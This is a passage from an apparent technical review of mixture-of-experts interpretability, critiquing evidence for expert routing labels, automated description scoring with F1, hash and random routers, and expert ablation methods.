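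An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that close scores are common. They removed the weaker directions from the hidden states of 50,000 mathematical tokens and checked whether the ranking of experts changed. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but when they kept 1,200 of 2,048 directions, the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may only have reordered experts that the model selected anyway. In their check of Proposition 1, which measures distance, they describe the difference remaining at 1,200 directions as negligible, yet keeping only that many directions was enough to reorder the experts for many tokens.

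Basing an explanation on a pair of similar sentences that go to different experts is therefore risky. The sentences may differ in a feature the router distinguishes, or the experts' scores may have been so close that a trivial difference changed the selection. Reporting $m$ alongside the selected experts would help readers tell which.

### What load balancing removes

Tokens' hidden states often share a large component, and Proposition 2 concerns how load balancing affects it. The hidden state of token $t$ is $x_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where $\mu$ is the shared component and the $\xi_t$ are individual differences that average to zero. If $\mu$ alone contributed scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 to four experts, it would favour the first expert for every token.

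Load balancing penalises this. Wang and colleagues use a simplified penalty, the squared distance between the average gate weights over $T$ tokens and an equal share for each of $N$ experts:

$$L = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{softmax}(Wx_t) - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of $N$ ones. When the scores $z$ are small, softmax is almost a straight line, $\text{softmax}(z) \approx \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} + \frac{1}{N}(z - \bar{z}\mathbf{1})$, where $\bar{z}$ is the mean score. Averaging over tokens cancels the individual differences and leaves

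$$L \approx \frac{1}{N^2}\,\big\lVert W\mu - \overline{W\mu}\,\mathbf{1} \big\rVert^2$$

This is smallest when $\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score. That changes neither the ranking nor the gate weights, so the router would respond only to the differences between tokens.

The derivation assumes scores close to zero, where the router scores all experts almost equally. It also leaves out the rest of training, which teaches the model to predict text. Wang and colleagues therefore expect real routers to weaken the shared direction without eliminating it. They found this pattern in gpt-oss-20b, where hidden states grew more alike with depth but the scores did not become noticeably more alike after layer 11.

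They did not find it in Trinity Mini or Moonlight, whose developers balanced the load without such a penalty. But those developers also used a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights during training), so the comparison can't separate the two possible causes.

If the theory is right, whether a model has an "Arabic expert" could depend on how developers assembled its training batches. Suppose the penalty applies separately to small batches, each taken from one document. In a batch of Arabic text, the tokens have their language in common, so the penalty pushes the router to spread them over all the experts. If each batch mixes many languages, the router can keep Arabic tokens together and still balance the load across experts. Wang and colleagues suggest their result might explain why Qiu and colleagues (2025) saw specialisation disappear when balancing over small batches,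 but did not train models to test this.

### Patterns that resist labels

The theory allows routing to follow subject matter if hidden states do. Wang and colleagues looked for cases where routing doesn't follow subject matter, starting with solutions by 60 models to 30 questions from a mathematics competition. They appear to have run all the solutions through the same three mixture-of-experts models, since expert numbers can't be compared across models. For each solution, they listed the busiest experts that together handled 80% of the routing. To compare two solutions, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one.

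Different models' solutions to the same question overlapped by about 60%, roughly as much as one model's solutions to different questions. Two solutions by the same model to the same question overlapped much more. So the overlap depended about as much on which model wrote the solution as on which question it answered.

The 60% overlap means little on its own. If every expert were used equally, each list would contain 80% of the experts, and two random lists would overlap by $0.8/(2 - 0.8)$, or 67%. Real usage is less even, which lowers the overlap expected by chance, but it could still be substantial. The comparison between the conditions is more informative. It is evidence against labels such as "the geometry expert", but not against "the mathematics expert", because every text was mathematics.

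Wang and colleagues also looked in Ling-mini, a different model from gpt-oss-20b, for prompts whose routing diverges once the model starts to answer. They compared three pairs of queries: different concepts in the same style, the same concept in plain and mathematical language, and competition problems to solve in different languages. Routing was nearly identical within each pair while the model read the prompts. Once it began to answer, routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. Three pairs in one model are too few to show how common each outcome is.

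A pruning experiment on gpt-oss-20b shows how relying on prompts alone can mislead. Wang and colleagues kept the 12 of 32 experts that were busiest on one hand-written paragraph and removed the rest. Pruning the last one or two layers this way raised the model's prediction error on prompts by less than 10%, whatever the topic. When they added the model's answers to the test text, the error rose substantially. Someone who had looked only at prompts would have concluded that 20 experts in each of those layers were dispensable.

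They suspect that the late layers are already preparing the first words of gpt-oss-20b's answer, which are much the same for every prompt. Removing the chat template (the standard text that marks whose turn it is) reduced the effect, which is consistent with this explanation. If they are right, the prompt's routing in those layers reflects the format of the coming answer more than the subject of the prompt.

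### What this leaves open

These results undermine explanations of routing that rely on broad domain labels. The domain statistics themselves still hold, and Wang and colleagues reproduced them with web text and mathematics. Apart from the pruning results, the evidence covers only which experts run, so an expert that receives an apparently random assortment of tokens could still perform a precise operation on each kind, as in the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis.

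Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts of six models. An expert's output is a sum over its neurons, in which neuron $n$ adds a fixed vector $v_n$ multiplied by its activation $a_n(x)$. They scored each neuron by the size of what it added over all the text in a domain:

$$I_n = \lVert v_n \rVert \Big(\sum_t \big[g(x_t)\,a_n(x_t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

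where $g(x_t)$ is the gate weight of the neuron's expert, or zero if the expert didn't run. They then took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons and samples from different domains shared 15–24%, against about 6% for random sets.

Some of the agreement within a domain must come from routing, because a neuron can't score highly if its expert rarely runs. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much overlap would remain if each expert kept the same number of top neurons but those neurons were chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, depending on the model. So experts that serve several domains can still contain neurons that are much more active in one of them, which routing counts can't show.

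The top neurons for multiple-choice questions and free-form text in the same category overlapped by only 35%, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format. Some neurons that look specific to medicine may therefore be specific to medical exam questions. The score also measures only the size of a neuron's contribution, not what the neuron does.

### Routers with no semantic reasons

We can see how a false explanation could fit by looking at routers whose true explanation is known. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) replaced the learned router with a fixed table that assigns each vocabulary entry to an expert. In the simplest version, the assignments are random.

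Suppose such a table covers 64 experts, and a common Arabic token that makes up 10% of Arabic text happens to land on expert 9. If everything else is spread evenly, expert 9 receives 11.4% of Arabic tokens and 1.6% of the rest. In a corpus that is 2% Arabic, its lift for Arabic is about 6.5. The figure will hold up on fresh text because the table never changes. Yet the selection claim is false. The token would go to expert 9 in an English sentence too, and nearly all the other Arabic vocabulary goes elsewhere. (The function claim might still be true, because an expert that trains on a common Arabic token could learn something specific to Arabic.)

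Roller and colleagues used Reddit discussions to compare several ways of assigning tokens to experts in a single layer with 64 experts. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better.

| Assignment | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no experts | 24.90 |
| Learned router (Switch Transformer) | 23.65 |
| Random fixed table | 23.22 |
| Similar tokens share an expert | 23.90 |
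| Similar tokens go to different experts | 23.17 |
| By position in the text | 25.07 |

The random table beat both the learned router and the table that grouped similar tokens, even though grouping similar tokens would have given the experts the most natural-looking labels. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar tokens are the hardest to tell apart and so benefit from separate experts. Learned routing won in some of their other comparisons, including one with 16 experts in each of five layers (23.00 against 23.21) and one with a vocabulary of about 268,000 entries (31.76 against 32.32).

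*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models whose first several layers still use a fixed table to choose experts from the token's identity alone. Any label for these layers that explains the selection by context or subject is therefore wrong.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, claim that the arrangement of routing does not determine a language model's quality. They trained small models, of 76 to 84 million parameters, with five variants of cosine routing, which scores experts by the direction of the hidden state. Over 15 runs, perplexity ranged from 33.93 to 34.72, and every pair of variants passed a statistical test for equivalence within about one point of perplexity.

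The equivalence holds within that family, but differences outside it were larger. A standard linear router reached 32.76, although a cosine router with as many routing parameters came close, at 33.14. A router with frozen random reference points scored 35.03 and one that assigned experts by position scored 36.04, both worse than the 34.49 of an ordinary network with the same computation per token.

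Ternovtsii and Bilak also compared two training runs of the same design. The experts' weights did not match across runs, but the words each expert promoted overlapped with those of its best match by 0.13 to 0.15, which the paper reports as about 500 times chance. That baseline seems to be for one random pair of experts. If each expert's 20 words were drawn at random from the vocabulary of 32,000, the best of 1,024 pairs would overlap by about 0.03, so the real figure is closer to five times chance. The two runs apparently divided the work rather differently but performed almost equally well.

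Good performance is therefore weak evidence for a proposed explanation of why a router sends tokens to particular experts. This does not mean that the experts in a particular trained model are interchangeable. A companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026), reports that altering individual experts changed predictions in specific ways.

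### Several explanations of one network

Different models can reach the same performance by different means. Several incompatible explanations may also fit a single model, which is a harder problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

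They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its answers on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and looking for each one inside the network. In this test, the experimenter intervenes by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and making the corresponding change to the neurons, then checks that both give the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the search found 159 ways of mapping them onto the neurons. Intervening is better than counting, but it did not narrow the explanations to one here.

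The problem may be less severe in a language model. XOR has only four possible inputs, so rival explanations have few chances to disagree. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations per network when they trained the network on several tasks at once (up to four). But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

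The location of a computation is partly settled for experts, since each expert is a separate block of weights, but its description is still ambiguous. "Closes LaTeX environments" and "promotes a closing brace after a backslash command" would agree on most LaTeX documents. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not mind which description is correct, provided it works. An auditor would need to know, because the two descriptions could make different predictions on text that nobody has tested.

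### Attention and saliency

Researchers have already had this argument about attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each word in a passage. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that in many text classifiers they could substitute very different attention weights and get almost the same prediction. They argued that the original weights are a doubtful explanation of a prediction the model would also have made while attending to other words.

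Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each input while holding the rest of the model fixed, which doesn't show that any model would learn to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

The same reply applies to routing. If a different set of experts would have produced the same prediction, the model did not depend on the set it used, and a claim that it did is false. But an explanation of why the router chose that set may still be correct.

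The other precedent is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the models' learned weights with random ones and drew the maps again. With some methods, the maps hardly changed. Such maps may look convincing because they trace the object's edges, which are there whatever the model has learned. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later objected that the choice of tasks had confounded the test, so some of the failures might reflect the tasks rather than the methods.

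Expert labels could be tested in a similar way with little effort. Researchers could replace a layer's router with a random one, collect the tokens that each expert now receives, and write labels by the same procedure. If the new labels were as specific and convincing as the old ones, the labelling procedure would provide no evidence that the router had learned anything. But Yona and Greenfeld's objection suggests that this result would not prove the original labels wrong. A random router still receives hidden states from a trained model, and if those states separate Arabic from English, the labels could correctly describe where the tokens go under both routers.

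## Testing written descriptions of experts by prediction

An accurate description of an expert should let a reader predict which new passages the expert will be active on. Researchers have automated this test with two language models. The first, the explainer, reads passages on which an expert was active and writes a description. The second, the scorer, uses that description to judge whether the expert was active on each of a set of passages the explainer never saw. The routing record supplies the correct answers.

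In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) credit the idea of testing descriptions by prediction to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 and then use the descriptions to predict how strongly each neuron would respond to every token. Paulo's group introduced detection, a version at least five times cheaper, in which the scorer only answers yes or no to whether a whole passage fits the description.

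The usual score is again F1, calculated from precision $P$ (the fraction of the scorer's yes answers that are right) and recall $R$ (the fraction of active passages that get a yes):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If an expert was active on 10 of 20 passages, and the scorer predicts activity on 8 of those and 3 of the others, then precision is 8/11, recall is 8/10, and F1 is 0.76.

### Labels for whole experts

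Before labelling experts, Herbst and colleagues looked for evidence that single labels could work. They used probes, simple classifiers that use a component's activations to predict whether a token has some property, such as being a verb. A $k$-sparse probe can use only $k$ neurons. If a probe does nearly as well with one neuron as with 64, the network has not spread the concept over many neurons. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts (16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX, 20 of code and 10 of the text's surface, such as capital letters). Probes of the mixture-of-experts models often did nearly as well with a single neuron as with more, while probes of ordinary models did noticeably worse with one. The gap was widest for models that run only a small fraction of their experts.

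A flaw in the comparison could produce some of this result. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the score of the best layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, they scored each layer by its best expert, using only the tokens the router sent to that expert. OLMoE-1B-7B has 1,024 experts, and the average expert would have about 156 test tokens from the 5,000 tokens per concept. The ordinary model OLMo-1B has 16 layers, with 1,250 test tokens for each. The highest of 1,024 noisy scores will tend to beat the highest of 16 steadier ones, unless the researchers picked the winner on separate tokens, which they do not mention doing. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the sparsest models, has 6,144 experts and about 78 test tokens for each, so the trend with sparsity could have the same cause.

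Even if every neuron in an expert responded to only one concept, that would not mean the expert had a single function. An expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons, and each could respond to a different concept. Herbst's group gets from neurons to the whole expert by assuming that the router sends each expert related tokens, which is close to what a label is supposed to establish.

To write the labels, they took one random sequence of 32 tokens from each document in the Pile until they had 2 million tokens, or about 62,500 sequences. For each expert, they kept the 40 sequences with the highest peaks in the length of its weighted output. The explainer received 20 of these, chosen at random. The scorer received another 10, mixed with 10 sequences on which other experts in the same layer were active. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was both the explainer and the scorer. Most experts scored above 0.8, and those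 in Qwen3-30B-A3B often scored above 0.9.

Those scores cover a very small part of what the experts do. If routing were independent from one token to the next, an average OLMoE expert would run at least once in 98.6% of 32-token sequences, and the top 40 are 0.06% of those sequences. Each expert was also tested on only 20 judgements. A scorer that is right 90% of the time would get all 20 right for about one expert in eight, so some of the perfect scores are probably luck.

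Herbst and colleagues examined five labels that failed, usually because the explainer had focused on a few vivid examples. One expert in layer 15 of OLMoE promotes ordinary verbs such as "pull", "call" and "raise". A few of its passages contained words like "defeat" and "prevail", so the explainer wrote that it predicts verbs of achievement and overcoming. Using this label, the scorer recognised only one in ten of the real cases. For an expert in layer 11, "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 passages, and the label covered only abbreviations, although the expert also helped to complete "jungle" and web addresses.

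A description can score high and still be wrong in a similar way. Expert 60 in layer 9 was labelled "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures", especially Asian and African ones, and the label scored 0.88. But one of the passages that activated the expert most strongly was a legal notice about the website GuruFocus.com. In their own case study of this expert, Herbst and colleagues conclude that it detects letter patterns, such as "iy" and "awa", and that meaning matters little. Both descriptions fit a passage full of Malawian or Maldivian names, so a test made mostly of such passages cannot show which description is right.

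### New sentences written from the label

A second experiment tested labels outside the corpus. A language model read only the label and wrote 20 short texts, each with a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". Herbst and colleagues checked the texts by hand and did this for ten random experts in each of three layers of OLMoE, which makes 600 texts. They then calculated how much each expert in the layer pushed the model towards the target:

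$$A = \text{LN}(v)^{\top} u_t$$

Here $v$ is the expert's weighted output, $u_t$ is the vector the model uses to score the target word, and LN is a linear approximation of the model's final normalisation step. Researchers call $A$ the direct logit attribution.

In most of the texts written for an expert, that expert was the top contributor to the target word or among the top eight. On control texts, written for other experts in the same layer, the router did not select that expert 80% of the time. The paper concludes that labelling whole experts "captures the true causal mechanics of the model".

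Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. OLMoE runs exactly eight experts per layer, so any expert that runs is in the top eight. Ranking first is stronger evidence, since a random expert would do so in only one text in 64. On the control texts, a random expert would be left out 87.5% of the time, because the router picks 8 of 64, so the labelled experts ran slightly more often than chance would predict. Split words may explain this. When the tokeniser had cut a trigger into pieces, the researchers used the piece with the highest routing weight, and with two pieces a random expert would miss both only 77% of the time. The useful evidence is the contrast between the control texts and the texts written for the experts, on which the same experts ran consistently.

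The sentences were based on the label rather than taken from the Pile, so a label that fitted only those 40 sequences would have done badly. But sentences based on the label can also fit other explanations. For expert 60, the texts mention Tokyo, Narendra Modi and Dhaka, so an expert that detects letter patterns could pass as easily as one that recognises non-Western names.

The experiment also doesn't remove anything from the model. It ranks attributions, which are calculated from an unmodified run. The value $A$ covers only an expert's direct effect on the target word and leaves out how later layers respond, though an expert in layer 4 has eleven layers after it.

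### One subject or many

Herbst's procedure requires a single hypothesis of 3 to 12 words, which suits an expert with one specialisation. A label that short could be enough under Lasy and colleagues' Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, but they favour the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, under which an accurate description has to list several unrelated kinds of text.

They give two reasons to expect one expert to handle unrelated kinds of input. The first is that an expert can use the same weights for bruises and diodes with little interference, because the two rarely come up together. Two branches of medicine would come up together more often and so interfere more. The second is the effect of balancing the load over small batches, discussed earlier. That argument is weaker for OLMoE, whose training batches held 4 million tokens and so presumably covered many subjects, unless its developers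 balanced the load over smaller pieces of each batch.

They tested the hypotheses with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set. Each direction, or feature, tends to correspond to one concept. The autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b have 131,072 features, of which about 64 or 128 are active on any token.

For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted its selection, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one coherent domain, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. On average they fell into 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. Twenty features scattered at random over 50 equal clusters would occupy

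$$50\left(1 - 0.98^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

of them. The paper reads this as some thematic coherence within a largely unrelated collection.

The results are strong evidence against the idea that each expert handles one narrow subject. They are weaker evidence about how much coherence remains, because real clusters are rarely equal in size. If five large clusters held 60% of the features, 20 random features would occupy only about 12 clusters, which is close to the number observed for the experts. Shuffling the features among the experts would give a better baseline. A domain as broad as medicine might also span several of the 50 clusters, so requiring an expert's features to fall in one cluster is a strict test of the domain hypothesis.

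Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that a high count could also mean the router doesn't use any structure in the text. They take the good performance of mixture-of-experts models as evidence against this. But Roller and colleagues' random tables show that a model can perform well without grouping text usefully.

### How RouterInterp writes a description

RouterInterp, the method that Lasy's group built on the superposed hypothesis, first finds the features that help to select an expert. An expert's margin is its score minus the score it has to beat:

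$$m_i(x) = s_i(x) - \tau_i(x)$$

where $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. In the earlier example, with $k=2$ and scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 for experts A to D, B has to beat C's 0.5, so its margin is 1.0. C has to beat B, so its margin is −1.0.

The method then estimates how much of the margin each feature accounts for:

$$c_{if}(x) = z_f\, d_f^{\top}\nabla_x m_i(x)$$

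Here $z_f$ is the strength of feature $f$, $d_f$ is its direction, and the gradient $\nabla_x m_i(x)$ is the rate at which the margin changes as the hidden state moves. If a feature for injuries contributes 1.2 to B's margin of 1.0, removing it would leave −0.2 and C would run instead. RouterInterp favours features whose positive contributions are larger on tokens the expert receives than on other tokens, assigns each feature to at most one expert, and keeps the top 45 per expert.

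In the second step it collects two sets of passages for each feature. The feature is active in both sets, but the router picks the expert only in the first. In the third step, Claude Sonnet 5 reads all the passages and writes a single description, merging features that show the same pattern.

The description of expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b covers code and other technical writing, the last parts of brand names, electronic components, and words for injuries such as "bruised". Another expert responds to preprocessor directives in C and to herbs and spices. No short label would cover either expert, but a long list can include an item that fits almost anything. The explainer's instructions forbid catch-alls such as "technical text", yet the description of expert 2 includes technical writing from programming, mathematics, science, law and academia.

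Separate experiments support using many features. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier predicted routing with an F1 of 0.632 when it saw 32 active features per token, but only 0.185 when it saw one. The approach also depends on the quality of the autoencoder. In layer 16, where the autoencoder reproduced the hidden states least accurately, a classifier that used features did worse than one that used the same number of raw neurons (0.439 against 0.559).

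To score the written descriptions, Lasy and colleagues used 15 windows of text in which the expert ran on at least one token and 85 in which it never ran. The scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, saw certain tokens highlighted. These were the expert's own tokens in the first kind of window and random tokens in the second. The averages over the layers they tested were:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b (F1) | OLMoE-1B-7B (F1) |
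|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' labels | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp's advantage over the token list is about 65% on gpt-oss-20b, though Lasy and colleagues gave 57% in their conference abstract for the same work.

### Why the scores clash

The same labelling method scored above 0.8 for most experts in one paper and averaged 0.31 to 0.38 in the other. Part of the difference is arithmetic. Imagine a scorer that ignores the description and always says yes. Its recall is 1, and its precision is the fraction of passages on which the expert was active, $p$. So

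$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

With 10 active passages out of 20, $p$ is 0.5 and this scorer gets 0.67. With 15 out of 100, it gets 0.26. A score of 0.8 in the first test is therefore a modest improvement on 0.67, while 0.49 in the second is nearly double 0.26. Lasy and colleagues point this out and warn against comparing the absolute numbers.

The balance of active and inactive windows can also change which method scores highest. We can estimate the F1 that each of three kinds of description would get on an even split from their reported average precision and recall on gpt-oss-20b. RouterInterp's precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64 imply about 9.6 correct yes answers among the 15 active windows and 10.8 false alarms among the other 85, a false-alarm rate of 13%. With 50 active and 50 inactive windows, the same rates give 32 correct yes answers and 6.4 false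 alarms, for an F1 of 0.72.

| Description written from | Precision | Recall | F1, 15 to 85 | F1, 50 to 50 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent pairs of tokens | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.417 | 0.67 |
| Whole passages | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.417 | 0.76 |
| Passages grouped by feature (RouterInterp) | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.495 | 0.72 |
| Nothing (always yes) | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

These estimates are rough because they treat averages over many experts as if they described one expert. Still, the vague descriptions written from whole passages would probably score higher than RouterInterp's on an even split, which leaves fewer chances for false alarms. The 15% rate is the better choice for most purposes, since each expert in these models processes about one token in eight.

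Sampling probably matters as much as balance. Herbst's scorer only had to recognise an expert's most extreme passages, and the explainer had read others from the same top 40. Lasy's positive examples could be any window in which the expert ran. A label that fits the most extreme passages can fail completely on ordinary ones. For 19% of experts in OLMoE, the Herbst-style labels were so narrow that they scored exactly zero.

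Lasy and colleagues also say that their scorer is stricter, which is only partly true. It grades each match from 0 to 4 and rejects matches based only on shared words, but a grade of 2, defined as plausible but ambiguous or incomplete, counts as a yes. Herbst and colleagues tell their scorer to give a 1 if the highlighted tokens fit the description and a 0 if they clearly do not, with no instruction for cases in between. They do tell it to check the highlighted tokens and not just the general topic.

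Neither set of negative examples makes the test very hard. Herbst's negatives were passages on which other experts were active, so a label could pass if it only separated legal citations from chemical suffixes. Lasy's were windows in which the expert never ran. If each token were routed independently, only 1.4% of 32-token windows would meet that condition. Real routing is more clustered, which makes such windows more common, but they are probably still unusual and unlike the expert's normal text. The hardest and most informative negatives would contain the same word or feature in a context where the router picks other experts. RouterInterp shows its explainer such passages but uses random ones for scoring.

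The head-to-head comparison tested every description on the same windows, but it is less fair to the labels because they were written for a different purpose. Herbst's labels came from a prompt that requested an expert's computational role and supplied the tokens that the expert promotes. One label says that an expert predicts "mechanics, stats, and character classes" in role-playing games, while the tokens the router sends to it are mostly words like "and" and "of". A scorer that checks the label against the highlighted "and" may reject a correct account of what the expert does next. RouterInterp's descriptions are also much longer. Going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description and raised the score by about 0.03, so part of its lead comes from having room to list more cases.

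### Further controls

Testing descriptions over the whole range of activity shows which ones fit only the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues did this for autoencoder features by drawing ten test passages from each tenth of a feature's range of activation. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more of the weakly active ones. Descriptions written from the full range could be too broad. Researchers could test descriptions of experts in the same way by sorting tokens by the length of the expert's weighted output vector.

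Testing on a second corpus can also reveal that a description fits only the dataset it came from. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that individual neurons in BERT, an earlier language model, seemed to encode one simple concept within a single dataset, but the concept changed with the dataset. A survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), gives an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron over four datasets. Both groups who described experts used the Pile, which mixes many sources and so offers some protection. But *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) notes that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest examples all came from one part of the Pile. Herbst's labels are based on sets of 40 strongest examples, so it would help to report how many sources each set came from.

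Shuffling the labels among experts would measure how specific they are. If expert 32's label predicts expert 38's activity as well as expert 38's own label does, a good score reflects something the whole layer has in common. This could happen in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, where the label for expert 38 in layer 4 is "Mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms" and expert 32's is "Mid-word tokens within technical terms, URLs, and proper nouns". Paulo and colleagues included random descriptions in their comparisons, but neither paper on experts reports a shuffle for its detection scores, which would require only another round of scoring. One could also delete a correct item from a description or add a false one, and check that the score falls. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) includes similar checks for missing and extra labels.

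Researchers could also use detection scores to quantify the random-router test described earlier, by comparing the scores of descriptions written for a random router with those written for the trained one. When listing known limitations of sparse autoencoders, Herbst and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, whose title states that autoencoders can interpret randomly initialised transformers.

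The language model that scores the descriptions might read them differently from people. Lasy and colleagues had two people and the model judge the same 150 passages for 25 experts. The people agreed with each other 81% of the time and with the model 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.49 between the two people and 0.60 between the people and the model. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human reader, although human readers often disagree about whether a passage fits a description. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement does not apply here, because the people did the same task as the scorer, with their answers checked against the routing record, and were not asked whether the description sounded right.

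### From prediction to dependence

A description that predicts routing well on ordinary passages, against difficult negatives and on a second corpus would be good evidence about which tokens the router sends to an expert, which is the observable part of the selection claim. But when two descriptions make the same predictions, their accuracy doesn't show which, if either, gives the cause. For expert 60, this could be tested by writing English brand names with the right letter patterns and Asian names without them, then checking which ones the router sends there. RouterInterp's first step comes closer to identifying a cause than its final score does, because it estimates how the router's choice would change if a feature were absent.

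Results for autoencoder features suggest that how well a description predicts an expert's activity is a poor guide to what the model would lose without that expert. Paulo and colleagues compared how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity with how well the effect of altering the feature could be described, and found a slight negative correlation. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description.

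The label for the OLMoE expert that closes LaTeX brackets earned a perfect F1 of 1.0. For each token this expert processes, the router also picks seven other experts, any of which might promote the same brackets. The scorer would give the same answers whether or not they did, because it reads only the text and the label and never runs the model.

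## Removing and swapping single experts

To find out whether OLMoE needs its LaTeX expert to close brackets, researchers have to remove the expert and rerun the model. They remove experts in several ways, and whether an expert looks important can depend on the method.

### Four interventions

The most direct way to remove an expert is to set its output to zero. The other selected experts keep their gate weights, so the layer adds less to the residual stream. Masking sets the expert's router score to minus infinity before selection, as Salomone and colleagues do when they remove whole groups of experts from Command A+. The expert with the next-highest score then runs in its place, and the layer recalculates the gate weights. In patching, the experimenter replaces an expert's output with one recorded in another run, for example on a different sentence. The experimenter can also override the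 router and force the layer to use a chosen set of experts.

The four-expert example shows how much the choice matters. The router scores for A to D were 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so A and B ran with gate weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Suppose that A, B and C would raise the model's score for the correct next word by 1, 3 and 2 respectively if each had a gate weight of 1. At their actual weights, A and B together raise it by $0.62 \times 1 + 0.38 \times 3 \approx 1.76$.

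| Intervention | Gate weights | Change in the word's score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero B | A 0.62 | −1.13 |
| Mask B, so that C steps in | A 0.82, C 0.18 | −0.57 |
| Patch in an output of B that raises the word by only 0.5 | A 0.62, B 0.38 | −0.94 |
| Force the route to B and C | B 0.73, C 0.27 | +0.98 |

Zeroing measures what B contributed on this occasion. Masking is closer to what an engineer needs to know before deleting B, because the deployed model would also send the token to C. Masking costs less here because C adds 0.36 and A's larger gate weight adds another 0.20. In general, if expert $i$ replaces expert $j$ and $g'$ stands for the new gate weights, the layer's output falls by

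$$\underbrace{g_j E_j - g'_i E_i}_{\text{substitution}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{k \neq i,j} (g'_k - g_k)\,E_k}_{\text{renormalisation}}$$

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) analyse the same two effects in *REAP the Experts*. They expect substitution to dominate, since renormalisation only rescales existing outputs. The replacement can even be an improvement. If C raised the word's score by 6 instead of 2, masking B would raise the score even though B was useful.

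Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally consider zeroing a component unprincipled unless zero is its default value, and often substitute its average output. Zeroing suits experts fairly well, because an expert contributes exactly zero whenever the router doesn't select it. But zeroing a selected expert leaves the layer running with $k-1$ experts, which it never did in training.

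### Routing statistics and the cost of removal

An engineer who prunes experts by their routing statistics assumes that removing an expert with higher values degrades the model more. Engmann and colleagues tested this assumption on OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They used four statistics: how often an expert runs, the length of its output vector, its average gate weight when it runs, and the standard deviation of its activations.

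For each statistic and each of five layers per model, they sampled 200 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each token they zeroed the highest-ranked of the selected experts and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token. Then they restored it and did the same with the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic is valid, removing the highest-ranked expert should worsen the prediction more on average. They expressed the difference as Cohen's $d$, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

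Three models, four statistics and five layers make 60 combinations, or cells, and none of them passed. Passing required a $p$-value below 0.0025 on a t-test (0.05 divided by the 20 cells per model) and a consistent result on a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks and so depends less on a few extreme tokens.

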